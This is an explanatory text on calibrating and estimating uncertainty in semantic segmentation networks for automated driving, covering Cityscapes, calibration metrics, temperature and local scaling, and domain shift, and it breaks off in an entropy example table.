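# Uncertainty estimation and unknown-object detection in semantic segmentation for automated driving

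## What a segmentation network outputs and how it fails

Semantic segmentation assigns each pixel of an image one of a fixed list of classes, such as road, person or car. Automated vehicles can use it to turn camera images into a description of the street. Neural networks segment images well on average, but they have two weaknesses that matter for safety. Their predicted probabilities are often higher than their actual accuracy, and they have no label for objects outside their training classes. Uncertainty estimation tries to estimate reliably how likely the network is to be wrong at a given place in the image. Unknown-object detection tries to find objects that belong to none of the classes.

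### From pixels to labels

Much of the research starts from the dataset that Cordts, Omran and colleagues (2016) published in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*. A camera behind a car's windshield recorded the street scenes in 50 cities, most of them German. Annotators outlined the contents of 5,000 images by hand, which took more than an hour and a half per image. Of these, 2,975 are for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing. The annotators used 30 classes, but the benchmark drops the rarest and scores 19: road, sidewalk, building, wall, fence, pole, traffic light, traffic sign, vegetation, terrain, sky, person, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle and bicycle. When different annotators labelled the same 30 images, they agreed on 96% of the pixels.

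A Cityscapes image measures 2048 × 1024 pixels, according to *Semantic Scene Segmentation for Robotics* (2024), or about 2.1 million in total. A segmentation network takes in the colour values and returns 19 raw scores per pixel, called logits, one for each class. At full resolution, that makes about 40 million scores per image. Many networks save time and memory by working on a coarser version of the image.

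A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the 19 logits of a pixel, $z_1$ to $z_{19}$, into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{19} e^{z_j}}$$

Engineers read $p_k$ as the probability that the pixel belongs to class $k$. The label then follows from the argmax rule, which picks the class with the largest probability:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \; p_k$$

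Each pixel is given its most probable class, and the probability of that class is the confidence. Neighbouring pixels with the same label form a segment, so a pedestrian on an empty pavement should appear as one connected patch of "person". Choosing the most probable class weights all mistakes equally, so labelling a person as road counts as no worse than labelling road as a person.

### The mattress on the road

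None of the 19 classes covers a mattress in the driving lane. The labelling guide that Cordts and colleagues gave the Cityscapes annotators has a group for movable things that fit nowhere else, such as bins, luggage, animals, chairs and tables, but Cityscapes' *Dataset Overview* lists this group as void and excluded from every evaluation. In Cordts and colleagues' own training runs, void pixels produced no gradient and so never changed the network's weights. A network can therefore have had suitcases in its training images and still have learned nothing about what to output for a suitcase.

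The network computes 19 logits for each mattress pixel, as it does for every other pixel. Softmax normalizes them to sum to one, and argmax picks the largest, so the pixel always receives one of the 19 known classes. According to *VOLA* (2026), a paper on open-world driving, content outside the label set disappears into the background, is ignored by the system, or is assigned to the nearest known class. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, calls the underlying premise the closed-set assumption, which holds that no classes exist beyond those in the training, validation and test data. Dropping this assumption makes the task considerably harder, because the set of unknown classes has no bound.

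Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose a pixel has a logit of 6 for road, 3 for sidewalk, 2 for car and 0 for each of the other sixteen classes. Softmax gives road about 90%. Subtracting 5 from all nineteen logits leaves road with 1, sidewalk with −2, car with −3 and the rest with −5. Road still gets the same value, because the common factor $e^{-5}$ cancels from the numerator and denominator. A value of 90% therefore means only that road fits much better than the other eighteen classes, and a pixel that scores poorly for every class can get the same value as a clean patch of asphalt.

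The network may spread its probabilities at the mattress over several classes, and some detection methods depend on that. But *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), reports that networks often give wrong labels to unfamiliar objects with high confidence. Mask2Former, a newer architecture that several of the strongest detectors build on, does not remove the problem by itself. It first groups pixels into masks and then classifies each mask, with "void" as an extra option. A pixel's scores can then be low for every known class at once, which is useful information, but the final label map still uses only the known classes.

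### Four ways to fail

*Detection of False Positive and False Negative Samples in Semantic Segmentation* (Rottmann, Hüger and colleagues, 2020) sorts failures by segment instead of by pixel. It compares the network's output with human-drawn labels (the ground truth).

- A false positive is a predicted segment that has no overlap with its class in the ground truth. The network marks a person where there is only the shadow of a tree, and the car may brake for nobody.
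- A false negative is an object that the network misses completely. A child stands between two parked cars, and every one of the child's pixels comes out as car or sidewalk.
- An out-of-distribution object belongs to none of the training classes, like the mattress or a sheep that has strayed onto the road.
- In an adversarial attack, somebody manipulates the sensor's input to force one of the first two errors, for example with a printed pattern that makes the network lose a pedestrian.

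Under these definitions, a pedestrian does not count as a false negative if the network labels one shoe correctly and the rest of the pedestrian as road. Detecting such cases requires a graded measure of overlap.

These categories can overlap in practice. A mattress labelled as road looks like an overlooked obstacle, while one labelled as car adds a car that is not there. The cause still matters because it determines what can help. A network that misses a pedestrian has learned the class "person" and may still assign it some probability, though less than it assigns the winning label. Rottmann and colleagues attribute part of the problem to class imbalance, since pedestrians cover few pixels even in images that show several of them, and a rule that picks the most probable class tends to miss rare ones. A different decision rule could not label the mattress correctly, because none of the 19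 classes fits it.

### Unfamiliar objects and unfamiliar conditions

Domain shift is a change in the appearance of known things without new object classes. A car in fog, unlike a mattress, still has a correct label on the list, but its pixels look unlike the training images. Night and foreign streets can also cause domain shift. Networks trained on Cityscapes are vulnerable to it because all the scenes are from daytime and Cordts and colleagues deliberately recorded no heavy rain or snow. *ICM* (2026) addresses domain shift alone. It adapts networks from Cityscapes to adverse weather and scores them on the same 19 classes.

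Even mild changes in conditions affect a network's scores. Cordts and colleagues trained a network on their 500 validation images and compared its results across subsets of the test images. It did 4.5 percentage points better in cold, mostly cloudy conditions and 0.9 points worse in warm, sunny ones. They attributed the difference to softer light.

*What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, a survey of road-scene datasets by Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025), also separates unseen object categories from abnormal weather and lighting. This distinction matters in practice because snow changes the whole image. A detector that reacts to anything unusual could flag most of a snowy street, making the one real obstacle hard to pick out from the false alarms.

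Terms vary between authors. Shoeb and colleagues use "anomaly" only for a rare example of a known class, such as an odd-looking vehicle, and "out-of-distribution object" for something from an unknown category. Under these definitions, a pedestrian in a carnival costume is an anomaly, because pedestrians are a known class. Many other papers use "anomaly" for both, and an "anomaly score" is usually a number per pixel that should be high on an unknown object.

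Uncertainty also comes in two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input. For example, a distant upright shape at dusk, ten pixels high, might be a person or a post, and more training images would not add the missing detail to this one. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. The mattress raises this kind, and a few hundred labelled mattresses could reduce it. Fog raises both kinds, since it hides detail and also looks unfamiliar.

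Epistemic uncertainty is the part that matters for finding unknown objects. A method that measures only total uncertainty will also respond to the distant post. Shoeb and colleagues caution that epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are often very hard to separate in practice because they tend to rise and fall together.

### Counting errors

Researchers use a few measures repeatedly, and one example can illustrate them all. Suppose a set of test images has 10,000 pixels in total, 100 of which lie on an unknown object. A detector gives each pixel one of four possible anomaly scores and flags those that score above a threshold set by an engineer.

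| Threshold | Object pixels flagged | Normal pixels flagged | Precision | Recall | IoU | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60 | 40 | 60% | 60% | 43% | 0.4% |
| Medium | 80 | 120 | 40% | 80% | 36% | 1.2% |
| Loose | 95 | 990 | 9% | 95% | 9% | 10% |
| Flag everything | 100 | 9,900 | 1% | 100% | 1% | 100% |

Precision is the share of flagged pixels that lie on the object. Recall is the share of the object's pixels that the detector flags. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of correctly flagged pixels divided by the number of pixels that are flagged, on the object, or both. At the medium threshold, IoU is 80 / (80 + 120 + 20), or 36%. The false positive rate is the share of normal pixels that the detector flags.

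The other three measures describe the detector across thresholds. FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the object's pixels. It is 10% here, which on a full Cityscapes image would mean about 200,000 wrongly flagged pixels. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Summing each gain in recall times the precision at that step gives 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.09 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 0.45. AUROC is the area under the curve of recall against false positive rate. It equals the chance that a random object pixel scores higher than a random normal one, with ties counting half, and is 0.96 here.

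The same detector looks excellent by AUROC and mediocre by AP because normal pixels outnumber object pixels 99 to 1, and hundreds of false alarms barely change a false-positive rate computed over 9,900 normal pixels. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5 and an AP of about 0.01. Shoeb and colleagues prefer AP because of this imbalance. They consider FPR95 more relevant to safety, though both metrics count pixels and can hide a missed small object.

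The usual metric for ordinary segmentation is mean IoU, which is the IoU of each class over all test pixels, averaged over the 19 classes. The best network in the 2016 Cityscapes paper reached 67.1%, with 97.6% for road, 78.9% for person and 55.0% for rider. Shoeb and colleagues report 83% for a network they built on DINOv2, a large pretrained image model. IoU is biased towards objects that cover a large area, as Cordts and colleagues point out, so the 83% does not show how many distant pedestrians the network missed.

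### Where segmentation sits in a vehicle

In the classic design, sensors send data to a perception module, which describes the surroundings. Prediction estimates what other road users will do, planning chooses a path, and control turns that path into steering and braking. Segmentation is part of perception. Hammam (2026) explains in *Uncertainty Modelling and Out-of-Domain Identification for Object Detection in Automated Driving* that all later modules use perception's output, so an error there can lead to a bad manoeuvre.

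A safety layer is the set of components around the perception network that check its output during driving and can change what the vehicle does. It may correct the network's probabilities, estimate their uncertainty, search for unknown objects, raise an alarm and trigger a fallback. Hammam's examples of fallbacks are slowing down or leaving a wider gap when confidence is low, and planning cautiously or calling for human supervision when an unknown object appears.

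Automated vehicles rarely rely on semantic segmentation alone for perception. Semantic segmentation merges two pedestrians walking side by side into one region, but object detection draws a box around each, and instance segmentation outlines them separately. 3D occupancy prediction divides space into small cells and estimates what fills them. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can detect a mattress as a solid object even if no class list includes it.

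Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, combines several of these. Its post *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects, "semantics" and learned numerical summaries. The post does not specify whether "semantics" includes a label for every pixel. A separate onboard layer checks the trajectories that the driving model proposes, much later in the process than a check on pixels would come. Tsui's slides, *ML at Waymo* (2026), show the same basic design.

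By contrast, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), a summary page for a talk by Tesla's AI chief Ashok Elluswamy, describes the company's system as a single network trained end to end, from sensor input to driving action, using cameras but no lidar or radar. Waymo (2026) argues that a pure end-to-end network risks failures that nobody can explain. Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument, and Teslarati reports that Tesla has built tools to make its network easier to interpret and test.

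Driving systems with separate modules and those with a single network may differ less than the companies suggest. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out that Waymo also trains its modules end to end, and that Wayve, a British company known for the single-network approach, includes a "safety expert sub-system" in its own diagram. The article identifies one advantage of separate modules, which is that engineers who know what is in a scene can check whether the perception module found it. The methods built on Cityscapes need that sort of output because they use class scores or internal features for each pixel, and a network that converts camera images directly into steering may never produce a label map for them to check.

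## Calibrating softmax probabilities

A network is well calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of the pixels to which it assigns a 90% probability of road, about 90% should be road. Most segmentation networks are overconfident, so predictions made with 90% confidence may be correct only 80% of the time. Post-hoc calibration corrects the probabilities after training by applying a small function to the network's outputs, without changing its weights.

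### Measuring calibration

Ding, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Local Temperature Scaling for Probability Calibration*, call a segmentation perfectly calibrated in a region of the image if its pixels satisfy

$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class, $y$ the true class and $\hat{p}$ the confidence. In a 10 × 10 image with a confidence of 0.7 at every pixel, about 70 of the 100 labels should be correct. The condition concerns only the winning class. A network can satisfy it and still give wrong probabilities to the other 18 classes, which matters for any rule that looks at the probability of "person" at a pixel labelled road. Good calibration also does not imply that the confidence is useful. A network that is right at 60% of pixels and reports 60% at every one of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence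 gives no hint of which pixels are wrong.

To estimate calibration from data, researchers sort pixels into bins by confidence and compare mean confidence with accuracy in each bin. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of pixels:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $n$ is the number of pixels, $M$ the number of bins and $B_m$ the set of pixels in bin $m$. Suppose the top bin holds 60% of all pixels and has a mean confidence of 0.95 but an accuracy of 0.85. Its gap is 0.10, so it adds 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06 to the ECE. If the gap in the other bins averages 0.05, they add 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, and the ECE is 0.08, or 8%. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each bin, and the points of an overconfident network lie below the diagonal.

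### Why training leads to overconfidence

Segmentation networks usually learn by minimizing cross-entropy, also known as negative log-likelihood. For one pixel this loss is $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives the true class. Ding and colleagues attribute overconfidence to this loss staying above zero even when every predicted label is correct. Suppose a pixel has logits of 4, 2 and 0 for three classes, and the first class is correct. Softmax gives that class 87%, for a loss of 0.14. Doubling the logits to 8, 4 and 0 raises the probability to 98% and cuts the loss to 0.02 without changing the predicted label. Training therefore keeps pushing the logits apart on images that the network already labels correctly. On new images, the larger logits also make the network confident in labels that are wrong.

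In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that the calibration of classifiers got worse even as classification error fell. Model capacity, normalization and regularization all strongly affected calibration, but they did not establish why.

Later work found a similar pattern in segmentation. *On Calibrating Semantic Segmentation Models* (Wang, Gong and Wang, 2022) compared different sizes of the SegFormer network on a dataset of everyday scenes and found that larger versions were more accurate but had a higher ECE. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2023) trained the largest SegFormer on Cityscapes. Increasing training from 80,000 to 160,000 steps raised mean IoU from 80.2% to 80.9% and ECE from 1.07% to 1.93%. Segmenter gained no accuracy from the longer training, and its ECE rose from 0.71% to 0.83%. Both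 results fit the explanation that training keeps enlarging logits after the predicted labels stop improving, though two networks are limited evidence. Higher accuracy does not itself seem to raise ECE, since de Jorge and colleagues saw no clear relation between mean IoU and ECE across network families.

Wang and colleagues also computed ECE separately for correct and incorrect predictions. It was much higher for the incorrect ones, and they conclude that mistakes drive miscalibration. The comparison is less informative than it looks. A group that contains only wrong labels has an accuracy of zero, so its ECE equals its mean confidence and would be large even for a perfectly calibrated network.

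### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction divides all logits by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With $T = 1$ the softmax output is unchanged, and logits of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. With $T = 2$ the same logits give 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The first class still has the highest probability, because dividing by a positive number keeps the logits in the same order. Temperature scaling therefore leaves the label map and the mean IoU unchanged. A temperature below 1 makes the probabilities more extreme, and a very high one pushes the probabilities of all 19 classes towards 1/19.

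Engineers choose $T$ by minimizing negative log-likelihood on labelled images that the network did not train on. Suppose 100 pixels in these images all have logits of 4, 2 and 0, and 67 of them belong to the first class, 24 to the second and 9 to the third. The average loss is 0.98 at $T = 1$, 0.83 at $T = 2$ and 0.89 at $T = 4$, so the best temperature is close to 2. Minimizing this loss reduces overconfidence here, although it encouraged it in training, because the network misclassifies some of the new pixels and confident mistakes produce a high loss. Each of the nine pixels from the third class contributes a loss of 4.1 at $T = 1$ and 2.4 at $T = 2$.

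Guo and colleagues called temperature scaling the simplest and fastest method they tried, and often the most effective. Ding and colleagues used it on CamVid, a driving dataset with 11 classes, and cut a network's ECE from 7.8% to 3.5%. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, it left the ECE over the whole image almost unchanged (12.4% before, 12.5% after). They suggest that these images vary too much for one temperature to suit them all.

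### More flexible calibrators

Several methods replace the single temperature with a more flexible function. In the table, $S$ is the softmax function, $z$ is the vector of logits and $\odot$ is class-wise multiplication.

| Method | Rule | Numbers to fit for 20 classes | Can it change labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | $S(z/T)$ | 1 | No |
| Vector scaling | $S(a \odot z + b)$ | 40 | Yes |
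| Matrix scaling | $S(Wz + b)$ | 420 | Yes |
| Dirichlet calibration | $S(W \ln S(z) + b)$ | 420 | Yes |
| Local temperature scaling | $S(z/T_v)$ at pixel $v$ | About 3,500 | No |
| Selective scaling | $S(z/T_1)$ at suspected errors, $S(z/T_2)$ elsewhere | Two temperatures and a classifier | No |

Vector scaling adjusts each class separately. If a network gives riders too little probability everywhere, a positive entry for "rider" in $b$ raises that probability. Matrix scaling also lets the logit of one class affect another, so a high logit for bicycle could raise the score for rider. Dirichlet calibration uses the same kind of matrix but applies it to the logarithms of the probabilities instead of the logits, a difference that matters when calibrating pixels.

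Ding and colleagues introduced local temperature scaling, in which a small convolutional network predicts a temperature for each pixel from the image and the logits. This can lower confidence at the edge of a pedestrian while keeping it high inside a building. On COCO, where a single temperature had failed, the method reduced ECE to 10.0%. On CamVid, whose scenes resemble one another, it reached 3.4%, hardly better than a single temperature.

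Wang and colleagues propose selective scaling, in which a binary classifier predicts which pixels the segmentation model has misclassified. Those pixels get a high temperature $T_1$, and the others usually keep their logits, with $T_2 = 1$. A better classifier allows a higher $T_1$. In their experiments, selective scaling consistently calibrated better than the other methods, both on familiar data and after a domain shift. However, it depends heavily on the classifier, and with $T_2 = 1$ a confident mistake that the classifier overlooks stays as confident as before.

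### Shifted logits and changed labels

Subtracting 5 from all the logits of a pixel leaves its softmax probabilities unchanged, as in the earlier road example. A calibrator should therefore give the same result before and after the shift. In *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026) call this property translation invariance and show that several standard calibrators lack it.

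For example, vector scaling with $a = (0.8, 1, 1)$ and no $b$ turns logits of 4, 2 and 0 into 3.2, 2 and 0, which gives the first class a probability of 75%. Adding 10 to each of the original logits doesn't change their softmax probabilities, but the calibrator turns the new logits of 14, 12 and 10 into 11.2, 12 and 10. The first class then drops to 28%, and the second becomes the most likely at 63%.

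An image classifier has one such offset per image, whereas a segmentation network can have a different one at every pixel. Kirscher and colleagues tracked the offset with $\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$, which rises by exactly $c$ when all logits rise by $c$. The standard deviation of this quantity within a Cityscapes image averaged 2.5, so the offset varies in practice. They caution that this figure does not predict how much the offset harms a given calibrator's performance, because a calibrator can learn to be nearly invariant to it. Some detectors of unknown objects use $\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$ as an anomaly score, so the offset may be useful even though it does not affect the class probabilities.

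One way to restore invariance is to require that all rows of the matrix $W$ have the same sum. A shift of the logits then shifts all of the calibrator's outputs equally, and softmax cancels it. The other way is to feed the calibrator log-probabilities, which do not contain the offset. Dirichlet calibration already does this. Local temperature scaling originally uses logits, but its small network can take log-probabilities instead.

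The second problem Kirscher and colleagues examine is that vector, matrix and Dirichlet scaling can change the predicted class. They give two reasons why this tends to make predictions worse. First, the calibrator minimizes only cross-entropy, whereas their segmentation networks were trained on cross-entropy plus a term that rewards overlap with the true segments. Second, a calibrator with hundreds of parameters can overfit a small set of calibration images.

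A matrix calibrator that never changes the predicted label is provably equivalent to temperature scaling, so forbidding label changes removes the extra flexibility of matrix scaling. The proposed solution is to fit a separate calibrator for each predicted class. If class $i$ has the largest logit, all the differences $z_i - z_k$ are zero or positive. The calibrator for class $i$ multiplies these differences by a matrix without negative entries, so they stay zero or positive and $i$ remains the predicted class. A stricter version preserves the whole ranking of classes. Both versions need about 8,000 parameters for 20 classes, and the number grows with the cube of the number of classes.

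For the Cityscapes experiments, they trained five copies of a segmentation network and averaged their logits (a later section covers ensembles). They split the 500 validation images into 50 for fitting the calibrators, 50 for choosing settings and 400 for testing, and repeated this with three different splits. To test robustness, they corrupted each test image with noise, blur, brightness changes, JPEG compression or artificial fog, without refitting the calibrators. The Dice score in the table measures overlap with the true segments, much like IoU, and boundary ECE gives extra weight to pixels near the edges of objects. All numbers are percentages.

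| Calibrator | Labels changed | Dice | ECE | Boundary ECE | ECE, strong corruption | Boundary ECE, strong corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 79.4 | 5.8 | 17.0 | 12.4 | 24.6 |
| Temperature | 0 | 79.4 | 1.2 | 7.9 | 7.1 | 13.6 |
| Matrix | 3.8 | 73.4 | 4.5 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 22.0 |
| Dirichlet | 2.3 | 70.4 | 3.5 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 16.0 |
| Local, from logits | 0 | 79.4 | 1.6 | 7.5 | 7.2 | 13.1 |
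| Local, from log-probabilities | 0 | 79.4 | 1.0 | 7.5 | 6.3 | 11.5 |
| Dirichlet per class | 5.0 | 74.2 | 3.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.5 |
| Per class, ranking preserved | 0 | 79.4 | 3.5 | 7.9 | 7.3 | 13.8 |

Matrix scaling changed 3.8% of the labels on clean images, about 80,000 pixels per image. Half of these changes made a correct label wrong, and 30% corrected a wrong one. The net loss was less than 1% of pixels, but the Dice score fell by six points, which suggests that much of the loss was in small or rare classes. The changes clustered along the edges of objects, where the top two logits are close. Under strong corruption, matrix scaling changed 8.1% of the labels.

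The evidence for translation invariance is stronger for matrix scaling than for local temperature scaling. On Cityscapes, both ways of making matrix scaling invariant lowered its ECE and boundary ECE, and the 95% confidence intervals for the differences exclude zero. For local temperature scaling, the advantage in ECE on clean images is small enough to be due to chance. Preserving the labels worsened calibration little or not at all on Cityscapes. A real trade-off appeared only on aerial photographs with two classes, road and background, where the unconstrained calibrator was better calibrated but lost a point of Dice. The same broad patterns appeared when a single small SegFormer replaced the original networks.

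Temperature scaling, the simplest method in the table, removed four fifths of the ECE on clean images with a single parameter, and calibrators with hundreds or thousands of parameters were not clearly better. Kirscher and colleagues recommend translation invariance by default, label preservation wherever later modules depend on the label map, and comparing several calibrators on separate images, since none was best on every dataset.

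### Neighbours, edges and bins

Fifty Cityscapes images provide more than 100 million pixels for fitting 420 parameters, but neighbouring pixels look alike and tend to be right or wrong together, so they carry far less information than the same number of independent samples. De Jorge and colleagues found that ECE stabilises at about 10,000 sampled pixels per image, half a percent of the total. The number of different scenes matters more. Kirscher and colleagues found that results were mostly stable with 25 or more calibration images, but that flexible calibrators became erratic with only five. Error bars should also account for the correlation between pixels, and Kirscher and colleagues compute theirs by resampling whole images instead of pixels.

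Miscalibration also varies across the image. Ding and colleagues measured it separately within two pixels of the edges between classes. On CamVid, the uncalibrated ECE was 22.8% near edges and 7.8% overall. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE near edges to 12.7%, still more than three times the new overall figure. Part of the problem is that annotators cannot trace every outline exactly, so a confident, correct prediction next to a misplaced outline counts as an error. Edges matter for driving because a distant pedestrian four pixels wide consists entirely of edge pixels by this definition. The overall average can hide errors there because it is dominated by the road and sky, which are easy to classify.

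ECE also depends on whether it is averaged over images or computed on pooled pixels. Suppose a network is overconfident by 10 percentage points on one image and underconfident by 10 on another, in the same bin and with equally many pixels. Averaging the ECE of each image gives 10%, while pooling the pixels first gives zero because the errors cancel. De Jorge et al. use this kind of example to prove that improving the calibration of two groups of images separately can worsen their combined calibration. Wang et al. and Kirscher et al. compute ECE per image, which prevents errors from cancelling between images, though not within one.

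Other variants of ECE change the weights. Average calibration error counts every non-empty bin equally, so the top bin no longer dominates because it holds the most pixels. For the uncalibrated networks in the table above, it is 12.2%, twice the ECE. Static calibration error averages over classes, so common classes such as road and sky don't dominate. Temperature scaling on CamVid reduced this error only from 9.9% to 9.4%, even though it halved the ordinary ECE. A network can therefore have a low overall ECE and still be poorly calibrated for a rare class such as "person". The choice of bins matters less. Kirscher and colleagues used between 20 and 50 bins for ECE and found that the values changed only slightly and the ranking of methods stayed stable. De Jorge and colleagues got nearly the same results with equally wide bins, equally full bins and a measure without bins.

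These differences make it risky to compare ECE values between papers. Comparisons within one paper are safer.

### In another city, in fog and at night

A calibrator fitted on Cityscapes learns only from daytime streets without heavy rain or snow. De Jorge and colleagues tested Cityscapes-trained networks on street scenes from Hyderabad and Bangalore, and on ACDC, a dataset of streets in fog, rain and snow and at night. They counted only the 19 Cityscapes classes, to test domain shift alone. The values below are percentages for the uncalibrated networks.

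| Network | ECE, Cityscapes | ECE, India | ECE, adverse conditions | Mean IoU, adverse conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (older design) | 0.65 | 5.20 | 19.63 | 46.7 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.81 | 5.27 | 20.07 | 60.6 |
| Segmenter | 0.83 | 4.14 | 18.59 | 63.2 |
| SegFormer-B5 | 1.93 | 6.46 | 21.37 | 59.4 |

All four networks appear well calibrated in conditions like those they were trained on, but in adverse conditions their confidence and accuracy differ by about 20 percentage points. The newer designs are no better calibrated than the ResNet, although they label far more of the scene correctly.

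Temperature scaling with a temperature fitted on Cityscapes improved calibration somewhat for all the networks, but calibration errors in India and in adverse conditions stayed well above those on Cityscapes. A temperature that corrects mild overconfidence on a clear day is too low for a snowstorm, and the method does not adjust it to the conditions in each image.

De Jorge and colleagues therefore tried two methods that adapt to the image. In the first, they sorted the calibration images into 16 clusters by appearance and fitted a temperature for each. They then used the temperature of the nearest cluster for each test image. This helped little when the clusters came only from Cityscapes images, because no cluster resembled a night scene. When the clusters came from all three datasets, the method worked about as well as fitting a temperature directly on the test conditions.

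Local temperature scaling did better, even when trained only on Cityscapes. In adverse conditions it clearly beat the single temperature, and for some segmentation networks it even beat a single temperature fitted on labelled images of those conditions. The small calibration network apparently learned cues for unreliable predictions that also apply in bad weather. For most segmentation networks, a calibration network given only the image did better in adverse conditions than one given only the logits. Training the calibration network on images from all the datasets further improved results in India and in adverse conditions, but worsened calibration on Cityscapes.

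Kirscher and colleagues found a similar pattern in their corruption tests. Temperature scaling cut ECE from 12.4% to 7.1% on strongly corrupted images, but this was still about six times the 1.2% it achieved on clean ones. Testing only on clean images would therefore have greatly underestimated the error. Judging by the uncalibrated errors, artificial noise and fog also harm calibration less than real bad weather, although the two papers used different networks and averaged differently.

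A more ambitious approach uses unlabelled images of the new conditions. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DA-Cal*, build on a common technique for adapting networks, in which a network labels the new images itself and then trains on its own labels. They add a small network that predicts a temperature for each pixel. There are no true labels with which to fit these temperatures, so the method judges them by their effect on training:

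1. The temperature network turns the predictions into calibrated probabilities.
2. A temporary copy of the segmentation network takes one training step with those probabilities as its targets.
3. The method tests the copy on images that combine pieces of a labelled clear-weather scene with pieces of a bad-weather scene, using the network's own labels for the latter.
4. It adjusts the temperature network so that the loss on these mixed images falls.

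The paper's theoretical argument for this is that calibrated probabilities and hard labels are equally good training targets on average, so a gap in performance between them must indicate miscalibration. This equality holds if each hard label is drawn at random from the true probabilities, but in practice the hard label is always the most probable class, so the argument is weaker than it appears. The measurements do not depend on this argument. The next table gives ECE in percent on ACDC for DAFormer and MIC, two networks adapted from Cityscapes to the adverse conditions. Li and colleagues weight the classes equally, so these values are not comparable with those of de Jorge and colleagues.

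| Calibration | DAFormer | MIC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8 | 18.9 |
| One temperature from Cityscapes | 20.2 | 15.7 |
| Local temperatures from Cityscapes | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| DA-Cal | 12.2 | 10.6 |
| Comparison: training on labelled adverse images | 12.6 | 8.8 |

Calibration on Cityscapes removed between a tenth and a fifth of the error, and DA-Cal removed nearly half. DA-Cal's result is close to that of training on labelled images of the adverse conditions, which still leaves an error of around 10%. This dataset average and that of de Jorge and colleagues both combine fog, rain, snow and night, so neither shows how large the error is in the worst of the four conditions.

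DA-Cal needs images of the new conditions before the car drives in them, as did the clusters when they worked well. A manufacturer could collect images of every kind of weather and region in the system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is allowed to drive. The calibrator would still not be prepared for a dust storm that nobody had photographed, and the confidence values would not indicate that conditions had changed.

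### The mattress after calibration

Calibration does not give the network a label for a mattress. With the logits from the earlier example, where road had a probability of 90%, a temperature of 2 lowers that probability to 46%. The drop is the same whether those logits come from a pixel showing a mattress or one showing asphalt, so it doesn't help distinguish the two.

No temperature can fully calibrate the confidence on the mattress. All 19 labels are wrong there, so the accuracy is zero, and a calibrated confidence would also have to be zero. But the 19 probabilities sum to one, so the largest is always at least 1/19, or about 5%. The usual measurements miss this failure because they skip such pixels. In the tests on Indian streets, for example, the ECE excluded autorickshaws because Cityscapes has no class for them.

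Calibrators that use the image as input can still help somewhat. In examples from de Jorge and colleagues, local temperature scaling assigned high temperatures to autorickshaws, billboards and bridges, which lowered confidence there. They also tested whether low confidence, without calibration, identifies pixels from classes that Cityscapes lacks. Most networks reached an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.8, which is better than chance, but many known pixels still had lower confidence than unknown ones.

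In *Reducing Overconfidence Predictions in Autonomous Driving Perception*, Melotti, Premebida and colleagues (2022) replace softmax in a system that classifies whole objects rather than pixels. Their method records how the logits of pedestrians, cars and cyclists are distributed in the training data, and uses Bayes' rule to compute how well a new object's logits fit each distribution. They report that softmax is particularly prone to confident errors on objects of unseen classes and that their replacement reduces the problem. Its scores, like those of softmax, still refer only to the classes in the training data. A lower score can serve as a warning, but unless another component acts on it, the planner receives the same label map, with the mattress marked as road.

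## Estimating uncertainty and predicting which segments are wrong

Uncertainty estimation computes a score that should be high where the predicted label is likely to be wrong. It calculates this score from the network's probabilities, without correcting them, or from several versions of the network. The basic methods give one score per pixel. One score per object is more useful for driving, so other methods combine the pixel scores over each predicted segment and estimate whether the segment matches a real object.

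### Entropy and disagreement

Confidence depends only on the winning class. Entropy uses all the class probabilities:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability. With 19 classes, it peaks at $\ln 19$, or 2.94, when each class has probability 1/19. The road pixel from the earlier example, with 90% for road, has an entropy of 0.52.

A high entropy does not reveal whether the image is ambiguous or the network lacks knowledge. Separating the two takes several models, or several versions of one model. If $p^{(1)}$ to $p^{(T)}$ are their probabilities for the same pixel and $\bar{p}$ is the mean, then

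$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{predictive entropy}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p^{(t)})}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \;\text{mutual information}$$

Expected entropy measures the average uncertainty of the models' individual predictions, and mutual information measures how much those predictions differ. The example below uses two models and two classes.

| Model 1 | Model 2 | Mean | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
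|---|---|---|---|---|---|
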